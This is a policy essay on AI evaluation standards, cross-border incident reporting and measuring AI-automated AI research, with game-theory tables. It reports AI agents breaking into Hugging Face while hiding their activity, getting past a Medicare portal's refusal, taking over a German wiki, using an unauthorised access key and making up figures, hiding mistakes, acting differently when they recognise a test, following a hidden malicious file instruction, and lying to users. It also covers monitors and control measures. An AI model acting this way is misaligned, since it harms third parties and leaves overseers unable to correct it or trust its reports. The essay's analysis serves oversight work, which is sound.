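The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts and OpenAI helped to found, is working on specifications that would turn standards and existing frameworks into criteria an outside assessor can check. For instance, where a standard calls for evaluators to document the model's tools, a specification might list exactly what the assessor should find in the file. Appia also wants evidence to be reusable, so that a bank buying an application could rely on an existing assessment of the underlying model. Reusable evidence would also make it easier for one country to accept another's results. OpenAI describes this as future work and names no finished specification.

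OpenAI says reports by outside assessors should disclose the system tested, its tools and the software around it, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. This largely matches the guidance from the ten governments' institutes, and that apparent agreement makes the contents of test reports the easiest part to standardise.

### When every country gets the same wrong answer

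If two laboratories run the same faulty test in the same way, their results will agree. One of the hacking tasks in the 2025 exercise told the agent to use a file named encrypt.txt, but the file was actually named encrypt.py. The mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every country that adopted this test would have underestimated the model, and the matching scores would have made the error harder to notice.

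The Canadian team found that agents behaved more safely in Farsi than in English when a harmless request led them to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. The team thinks the agents lacked the skill to carry out the instruction in Farsi, and expects them to become less safe as they improve. Under a standard that recorded only the pass rate, this lack of skill would have counted as safety.

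Publishing a test can also put its questions into the training data of later models, which raises scores even if the underlying ability hasn't changed. The Network's *Best Practice* suggests keeping the questions private, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes like the wrong file name. Agents may also look up the answers online during a test. The guidance recommends cutting off internet access where it isn't essential, but some tasks need it. In the 2025 exercise, an agent failed one hacking task in all ten attempts after it could not download a file that anyone with a web browser could get.

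Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. In the joint exercise, one agent agreed to invent a false identity and use it to apply for a US social security number, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It seems to have complied partly because it thought nothing was real. Another model might behave better than usual for the same reason. Under the guidance, evaluators should report any sign that a model has recognised a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers have no settled way to measure that. Later models are especially likely to recognise a widely used standard test, because they may have read descriptions of it.

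A model's ability to recognise a test affects some results much more than others. If a model breaks into a practice system without cheating, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But its refusal to commit fraud in a test it has recognised is very weak evidence of what it would do for a real criminal. A standard should therefore give less weight to good behaviour in a test than to a demonstrated ability, and should also call for evidence from real use.

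Early standards may also lock in poor methods. The maths benchmark in the 2024 pilot was already of little use for distinguishing between good models. If a law had named it, developers might still be running it. The usual response is to standardise reporting first. A standard could require reports to include the settings, the results for each task and the logs, and leave the choice of tests to a separate list that institutes can change every few months. Logs of dangerous tasks would have to go through secure channels between governments. In the pilot, sharing this kind of information was enough to explain the differences in results.

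Detailed reports of test settings and logs suit governments with specialists who can read them. A ministry with two AI staff wants one number it can trust, and it can't get that from a hundred pages of settings. Chemistry laboratories partly solve a similar problem by measuring identical samples and comparing the results. AI institutes could do the same by each running a few shared tests, with private questions and fixed settings, alongside their own. If two institutes got the same results on the shared tests but different results on their own, they would know that their own tests differed and that both institutes' testing procedures were probably sound. The institutes would first have to agree on what the shared tests should be for agents and red teaming, which the July guidance leaves out.

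## Reporting incidents and coordinating across borders

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered other organisations' computer systems. One organisation did not hear about it for nearly three months. An organisation in that position needed notification rather than better tests, but it was unclear who should notify it or how soon.

### Who knew about the incidents, and when

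From 10 July, the agents in OpenAI's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Before it knew whose agents were responsible, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that some internal datasets and credentials had been accessed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the alarm to Hugging Face the next day.

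The Australian case came first but took much longer to surface. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no sign that it had accessed patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face break-in.

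The US cases were milder. OpenAI agents read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and took public data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) also reports that the AI evaluation laboratory Transluce found that an apparent OpenAI agent had tried and failed to hack a site of the Education Department's civil rights office.

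| Organisation | Incident | OpenAI found out | Organisation heard from OpenAI | Public heard of OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | from 10 July | 20 July | by 21 July | 21 July |
| Australian government | 18 June | August | 10 September | 23 September |
| SEC and Census Bureau | summer | during the review | in the weeks before 25 September | 25 September |

Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also took months to report similar incidents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

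### What the Australian case leaves a drafter to decide

The first decision is what counts as an incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" because the agent had met a refusal and found a way round it. But the files were not sensitive, so a definition that required harm might not have covered the breach.

OpenAI had taken a narrow view of what to disclose once before. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (CNA, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*).

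The company has since supported a legal duty to notify. Lehane would require notification when a model bypasses another organisation's security controls without permission and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The Australian breach probably meets that test, though it is arguable whether a list of file names is material. The SEC and Census cases don't meet it because the information was public, and the attempt on the Education Department doesn't because it failed.

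Incidents are hard to rank by severity. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", which fairly describes the damage, but an agent that ignores a refusal from a government system is worrying whatever it finds inside. A single scale would have to put one of these considerations ahead of the other. A drafter could instead score separately the harm done and how far the developer had lost control of the model. The Hugging Face incident would score high on both, and the Medicare portal incident would score low on harm and fairly high on loss of control.

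Severity levels are also needed because of the number of incidents. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. A government office could not read that many individual reports, but it could read a few dozen serious ones and a quarterly count of the rest.

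If the portal's restrictions had held, Australia would have had only a near miss, as the Education Department did. Near misses are easy to leave out of a standard because nobody has been harmed, but reports of them may be the most useful for preventing the next incident. By late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to, but the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, adds that on 27 June responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. An internal rule that near misses go to one person with the power to stop a test might have prevented the July break-in, though a report to a foreign government probably would not have.

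The deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, but for at least the first six weeks it did not know there was anything to report. If the deadline ran from the incident, developers could be penalized for not reporting something they couldn't yet know about, but if it ran from when they became aware, developers that don't look for incidents would have an advantage. The sensible solution is to start at awareness and add a separate duty to monitor agents, which Lehane also supports.

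The report also has to reach the right agency. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, but Services Australia, the agency that deals with Medicare, did not inform the national cyber security centre until 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. A list of emergency contacts in each country would have saved most of those five days. The list would cost little to maintain, and countries could agree on it without first agreeing on anything about AI risk.

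A developer should also be able to send a notice before it knows what kind of event it is dealing with. OpenAI told the US agencies that a notice from the company did not mean there had been a security incident. That seems like good practice, since the organisation concerned has logs that the developer can't see and may be better able to judge.

The need for confidentiality conflicts with the need to report quickly here. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. If OpenAI had published the details in August, other intruders could have tried the same thing. But secrecy also helps developers avoid embarrassment. A standard could address both concerns by requiring developers to send a full report to the affected organisation and its national cyber agency at once, and to publish a summary after the repair or after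 a fixed period, whichever comes first.

### Deadlines in Europe, California and New York

Three sets of rules already contain deadlines for reporting AI incidents:

| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
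| California's SB 53 | "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | much the same as California | 72 hours | an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Definitions of an incident differ more than reporting deadlines do. California lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two, theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially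 higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody was reported hurt at Hugging Face or in Australia, so only the deception clause could apply to either case. It arguably covers the Hugging Face case, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing, but it seems hard to apply to the Australian one. New York's shorter 72-hour deadline would have made no difference, since it applies only to events that meet the definition, and the Act was not yet in force.

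The EU code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. If the Medicare breach was serious enough to count, then even if OpenAI discovered it only on 31 August, its notice on 10 September took twice the five days that the code allows. But reports under the code go to European authorities. None of the three sets of rules required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, or any other organisation whose systems its agents had entered.

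### The objection that Europe already has this

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Constantin (2026) objected in *OpenAI asks Washington to lead a global AI standards push* that Europe had already settled which incidents developers must report, and that OpenAI was asking for a rule it had already obeyed. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines in days. In September, OpenAI filed a report under Article 55 about the German wiki, where its agents had posted roughly 18,000 times over two months.

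The objection is right about the drafting. Anyone writing an international standard could start from the European categories and deadlines, and OpenAI's claim that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment needs qualifying for the same reason. ("Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.)

Its reach is weaker, because Europe can't oblige a company in California to inform a ministry in Canberra. The AI Act also mainly regulates models on the European market, and the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so lawyers can dispute whether the Act covered it. An international standard would add most by creating a duty to notify affected organisations abroad and by explicitly covering models in training. It would add very little if it only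 restated the European list under American leadership.

### What OpenAI's own framework adds

OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to investigate and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. It set no timetable for large investigations, including those that involve third parties.

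The framework includes behaviour that no law would cover. The first six reports include cases of models hiding mistakes from users, and one in which a model used an access key without permission after finding it online, failed to get the figures it needed and made them up. OpenAI will also publish reports before it has fixed the behaviour, so other developers can check their own models sooner. Its old practice was slower. It published the access-key case 114 days after discovering it on 25 May. As OpenAI points out, the six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs, because it chose which cases to publish.

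The obvious gap is that the large-investigation track, which covers the cases with victims, has no publication date. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face case would have fallen there (The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026)), and a breach of a foreign government's system presumably would too. There is a decent reason for this, since complicated investigations take time and early statements can be wrong. The EU code allows for that by requiring a short first report and letting the details follow, and OpenAI could do the same.

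Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said after the Hugging Face break-in that laboratories and governments needed a way to contain and monitor such escapes and disclose them to the people affected. "None exists today," she said (TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). OpenAI's framework provides a process for public disclosure but sets no firm deadline for notifying an affected organisation.

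### The channel between the United States and China

After the September talks that Curi reported, the US government announced a channel for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, and a wider dialogue on AI.

A warning channel between rivals has a different purpose from a reporting standard. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory breaks into the control systems of an American power company. US officials have to judge within hours whether it is an attack. A message from Beijing explaining that the agent escaped from a test, when it escaped and how to recognise its traffic could prevent retaliation that neither government wants. The message doesn't need to include test scores or a full explanation, and the two countries don't have to use the same benchmarks. They do need to agree on which events justify a warning, and each government will interpret "threatens national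 security" in its own way.

Relying on such a channel has two problems. A government that had attacked deliberately could use it to claim an accident, so the message would need details that the other side could check. A government can also only pass on what it knows. If the victim in July had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have warned Beijing before 20 July, because OpenAI itself didn't know until then. The channel can be no faster than the domestic reporting behind it, which is a strong argument for fixing domestic reporting first.

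### The collective-action argument as a game

Developers and governments learn from incident reports what has gone wrong. OpenAI also wants standards to solve the collective-action problem, and a simple game-theory example with invented numbers shows when standards would solve it.

Two developers, A and B, each have a model that needs more safety work. Each can delay or release now. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

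| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by releasing. Releasing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by delaying.

Even if each developer could see exactly what the other was doing, their choices would stay the same. A would still prefer 4 to 3 if it knew for certain that B was delaying. A standard that only made conduct visible would therefore fail here.

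Suppose instead that releasing early costs the developer 2, through a fine or a lost contract. A developer that releases early alone now gets 2, and if both do, each gets −1. Delaying is then better whether the other developer delays (3 against 2) or releases early (0 against −1). Any cost above 1 would be enough. If the developer pays only when caught, the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost has to exceed 1, so a cost of 2 works only if the chance is better than even. Common measurements and incident reports would raise that chance.

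Visibility alone can also work if the developers face the same choice repeatedly. A can delay as long as B does, then release in every round after B first releases. B would then gain 1 from releasing first and lose 2 in every later round. With these numbers, B has nothing to gain by releasing first if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. This fails if one developer thinks a single lead could be decisive, which is roughly the fear about recursive self-improvement.

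The game changes if the developers value safety more. Let mutual delay be worth 4 to each and lone release 3, with the other payoffs as before:

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now wants to delay if B delays, and to release only if B releases. Each will comply if it knows the other is complying, so no fines are needed. A doesn't have to be certain, because delaying is the better choice once A thinks B is more than 50% likely to delay. In this version, a voluntary standard with credible reporting could solve the whole problem.

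So the argument for purely voluntary standards depends on which game the laboratories are playing. In September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is only weak evidence that they are playing the second game, because a developer in the first game would say the same. Its best outcome is for the other developer to delay while it releases.

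Companies' behaviour is better evidence. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed, without waiting for a promise from anyone else, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been adept at lying to users in tests. Neither game describes that decision, because in both a developer that expects its rival to release should release too. Releasing a model with that fault would probably have hurt OpenAI's business. This fits the view of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, at least where customers would notice the fault.

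Those incentives are weaker when the damage falls on others. The tables contain no payoff for Hugging Face or the Australian government. The 2026 break-ins happened during training and testing, so an agreement to delay releases would not have stopped them. The choice that mattered was whether to continue at full speed with weak containment, and the same two games apply to it.

### Bengio's objection

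The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should not accept the companies' claim "that they are trapped in a race". He said the race "is the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves" (Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). In terms of the game, releasing alone is worth 4 to a company partly because its leaders have chosen to value being first, and they could choose differently.

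At the same session, Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe, but that the risks were "bigger than any one company" and required common global standards for testing. His reply reflects the risk represented by the zero in the table, that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Altman has taken a position closer to Bengio's, criticising firms that say they will be responsible only if others are (Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*).

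The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bengio is right that the race does not excuse a company's conduct, and the companies are right that one company's restraint may not reduce the total risk by much. They disagree less about the remedy than it sounds, since Bengio wants binding international frameworks, and a binding rule is one way to penalize early release.

His objection is strongest where a company gives up little by being cautious. OpenAI would not have lost its technical lead by telling Australia in August, and it does not need a treaty to set itself a deadline for contacting organisations whose systems its agents have entered. The remaining disadvantage is that a company that reports alone looks less safe than competitors that keep quiet. Requiring all companies to report would remove most of that disadvantage.

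## Measuring AI-driven AI research and deciding when to slow it

A lead in AI could become decisive if it let one company's AI build better AI faster than rivals could follow. It should be possible to measure whether this has begun, but the figures leading laboratories published in autumn 2026 are hard to compare. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

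### Three grades of research automation

Part of the confusion is that people use "recursive self-improvement" for situations that call for quite different rules:

- **AI assists researchers.** A person decides to test a new way of filtering training data, and an agent writes the script, starts the run and draws the graph.
- **AI runs research projects under supervision.** A person asks for a 10% cut in training costs, and agents spend a week choosing, running and interpreting hundreds of experiments. People set the budget, read the results and can stop the work.
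- **Fully autonomous RSI.** An AI system decides what the next model should be and builds it, and that model does the same for the one after, without anyone's approval.

Lehane distinguishes between these and writes that OpenAI wants to build automated researchers that work under human supervision. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI says it met its September goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants an automated researcher that can set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision.

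Anthropic has used the term RSI less consistently. In June, *When AI builds itself* reserved it for a system that could design and develop its successor entirely by itself, and said the company was "not there yet". In September, Anthropic's chief executive used it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that this was "starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements can both be true because the second uses a broader definition.

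A drafter could avoid the term and instead ask who chose the research question, who approved the computing time, and who judged the result good enough to use in the next model. If the company can name a person for each decision, the project is at most supervised research. This test would miss a person who approves things without understanding them. Someone who signs off 400 agent proposals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, but the paperwork would still show human supervision. The records should therefore include how long the reviewer spent on each proposal and how often they rejected one.

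### What a company would have to record

Each area that OpenAI wants standards to cover (research automation, human review and incidents) would need its own records.

A company would measure automation by logging, for each project, the hours people spent, the computing time agents used, who set the task and how often a person had to step in. It would measure progress by keeping dated capability scores for every model it trains, including models it never releases, because omitting those can change the result. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised an estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

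Review triggers need a list of events. A reasonable first draft might include these:

- an agent starts a training run above a set size, or changes the data or rewards used to train a future model;
- an agent edits the code that monitors or grades it;
- an agent obtains passwords or network access that its task did not include;
- a result goes into the next model before any named person has reproduced it.

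For each event, the company would record when the trigger fired, when a person reviewed it, what that person could see and what they decided. The review also has to reach someone with the power to stop the work, as with the near misses before the Hugging Face break-in.

The list has to be short because there are so many agents. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once inside Anthropic. Across more than a billion decisions, the company's monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. One person spending five minutes on each would take about a year to check them. A slower system that examines some logs afterwards flags one or two cases in every thousand. At that rate, a billion decisions would produce one to two million cases, which would take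 the same person 50 to 90 years to check.

Anthropic judges its monitoring by coverage, latency and escalation rate, which are roughly how much agent activity the monitors cover, how quickly they react and how often they pass a case on. These are sensible things to standardise, but a low escalation rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most of what goes wrong. A company could find out which by planting known violations among ordinary traffic and reporting the share its monitors catch.

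Incident classes could mostly follow those for other AI incidents. Automated research needs one extra entry, a list of the later models and datasets that the agent contributed to. If a company discovers in June that an agent falsified results in March, it has to know which models it has trained based on those results.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each released different figures on AI in their own research. The OpenAI figures below come from Kahn's report, the Anthropic figures from Infobae, and METR's from Mowshowitz. Decrypt published Google DeepMind's figures in October, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

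| Laboratory | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | mid-August | 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday in research |
| OpenAI | mid-August | the median researcher spent more than $600 a day on running agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile upwards of $7,000 |
| OpenAI | published September | more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention |
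| Anthropic | since August | Claude leads 26% of AI research and development and takes part in more than 90% |
| Anthropic | 13–20 July | 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work |
| Anthropic, measured by METR | since October 2025 | capabilities rose about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) |
| Google DeepMind | published October | no significant speed-up; about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute |

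Kahn's article opens by describing the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but OpenAI calls it "effort", which is an input. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the figure as one that finds something. The figure is also an average of uneven use, since the heaviest users spend more than ten times as much as the typical researcher.

METR's estimate and Google DeepMind's are closer to what a government would want to know, because both concern how fast models improve. Both may be right, since they describe different companies and use different indexes. But Google's staff have given differing accounts. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). At the end of November Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement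 a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported.

Explanations for faster progress also differ between laboratories. METR thinks AI research done by AI probably accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration. Google DeepMind attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. OpenAI's progress also accelerated steeply in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and computing power and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. A rising capability curve can't show which cause is responsible, because more chips and better agents would both make it steeper.

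### Why the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of speed

Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does that share *s* times faster. People do the rest at their old speed. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the human part still takes 0.2 of the original time and the AI part takes 0.08, so the whole goes 1/0.28, or about 3.6 times faster. The same 80% fits very different speeds:

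| Share done by AI | How much faster AI does it | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 times | 1.7 times faster |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times faster |
| 80% | instantly | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times faster |
| 26% | instantly | 1.4 times faster |

The last row uses Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of work that Claude leads. If Claude did that work instantly and helped with nothing else, the company would work only 1.4 times faster, well short of METR's estimate. To reach that estimate, the remaining work must speed up too. With invented but plausible numbers, if Claude did 26% of the work ten times faster, made another 64% one and a half times faster and didn't affect the other 10%, the company would work about 1.8 times faster overall. Extra computing power could account for the rest of METR's estimate.

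The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure of how much research it does. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. If writing code took up 30% of a research team's time, and AI wrote 80% of that code ten times faster, the team would work only about 1.3 times faster. This makes Google DeepMind's finding less puzzling, since AI also wrote most of its production code.

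The formula can understate or overstate how much agents help. It assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another, but agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But experiments need chips, and agents that propose ten times as many experiments help very little if the chips are already in use.

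A standard meant to track the speed of AI research should measure speed directly. A company could report how many months it took to achieve each fixed gain on a capability index and how much computing power it used for research over that period. The share of work done by AI is also worth recording because it is relevant to control. Staff at a laboratory where AI does 26% of the work probably know how their next model works, but they may not if that share reaches 95%.

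### Self-improvement thresholds in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote self-improvement thresholds into their safety frameworks before these measurements existed. The 2025 editions put them in different places:

| Framework | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
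| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | progress that took two years on average between 2018 and 2024 takes one |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | the model can fully automate any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost |

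A laboratory whose own models had doubled its pace of progress would have reached Anthropic's upper threshold. It may also have reached Google DeepMind's lower one, depending on what "substantially" means, but it would be far short of OpenAI's fivefold test. A common rule requiring each company to slow down at its own upper threshold would therefore slow one company but not another that was progressing just as fast.

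How much progress appears to have sped up depends on the baseline period. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy used the average from 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in the later period, a doubling by METR's measure is more than a doubling by Anthropic's. Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

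### OpenAI's limits and Amodei's waiting period

Proposals for slowing down have become more specific since the summer. Lehane wrote in September that governments should set "shared safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. He added that if OpenAI could not meet the bars without slowing the growth of capabilities, meeting them should come first. Kahn reports that Pachocki expected and hoped that, until such bars exist, voluntary slowdowns would become common.

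On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 40%. At a loss of 0.76, the probability is 47%. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki said that a model at about that level began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects more new abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, though OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

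An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't require settling how much of the progress came from AI. But Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Laboratories test on different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Text is also never fully predictable, so no model can go below some unknown floor. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.89 would remove about 6% of a model's avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20%. Small steps near the floor may therefore reflect large gains in ability, so a limit there would have to be very exact.

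Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI's post of 30 November was only slightly more specific, saying that the test for passing the first threshold should be how well people can monitor the model.

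Amodei bases his September essay on two worries. He thinks that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI now contributes to its own development, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that current models are worth studying and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

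Amodei's plan has three steps, which can overlap. First, companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They need government help with this because some of that coordination may break competition law. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

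Amodei's more precise sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to NTV's Turkish report, *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next generation, with narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing. Anthropic has begun its own trial with a 14-day wait.

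The wait would limit how often a company could hand its research to a new model, even if AI became so good at research that building a successor took almost no time. A 90-day wait would allow about four handovers a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. The rule would have little effect while a new model takes many months to build, but a large one if that time collapsed, which is when slowing the research would be most useful.

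It would limit how often a company passes work to a new model, but not the size of each improvement. The previous model could continue the research in the meantime. Drafters would also have to define a "new" model, or companies will describe each one as an update. The exemption for safety work is awkward too, because a better method of training a model to follow instructions usually makes the model more useful as well.

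Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay. Whether the delay helps depends on what staff do during it, which can be measured. NTV reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety, alignment and oversight, and plans to move more than 100 others. Infobae's 6% figure for safety computing covers only one week in July, so a second measurement in December would be a fair test of the delay.

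### Thresholds that trigger too late

OpenAI's fivefold threshold can only confirm an acceleration that has already happened. A laboratory that ran at five times the 2024 pace for three months would have made fifteen months' worth of progress before anyone could call the pace "sustained". OpenAI's framework also has an earlier test, the superhuman research agent, but people inside the company may disagree about whether it has been met.

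Estimates have also risen quickly. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 later put the factor at 1.5 or more, and METR's report, about six weeks after that, put it at about two.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 makes it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold set at a doubling. On the central estimate, it roughly has. A rule that required the whole range to be above two would not yet apply, and might not for a long time, because the data are noisy. If the rule instead applied as soon as the top of the range reached two, it would probably have taken effect months earlier. A standard must specify which test it uses. For a danger that compounds, the top of the range seems the better choice, although some laboratories would then slow down unnecessarily.

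Routine measures in project logs are probably the better early signals. If the share of long tasks that need human intervention falls from over half to a tenth within a few months, the laboratory's AI is moving from assisting researchers towards working autonomously, regardless of the laboratory's capability index. These measures are easy to misread on their own, so they are better suited to triggering a duty to notify a regulator than a duty to stop.

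### Evidence that only the company holds

Nearly all of the figures above come from the companies. METR's report is the main exception, but METR depended on Anthropic's invitation, data and staff interviews. Anthropic then redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted in a post that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a full account of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

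That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker one to keep them from a government, which could receive the full version under the same secrecy as other industrial information. OpenAI's perplexity figures have a similar problem because they come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). An evaluator with access could run the same test on hidden text for two companies, which would also address the comparison problem.

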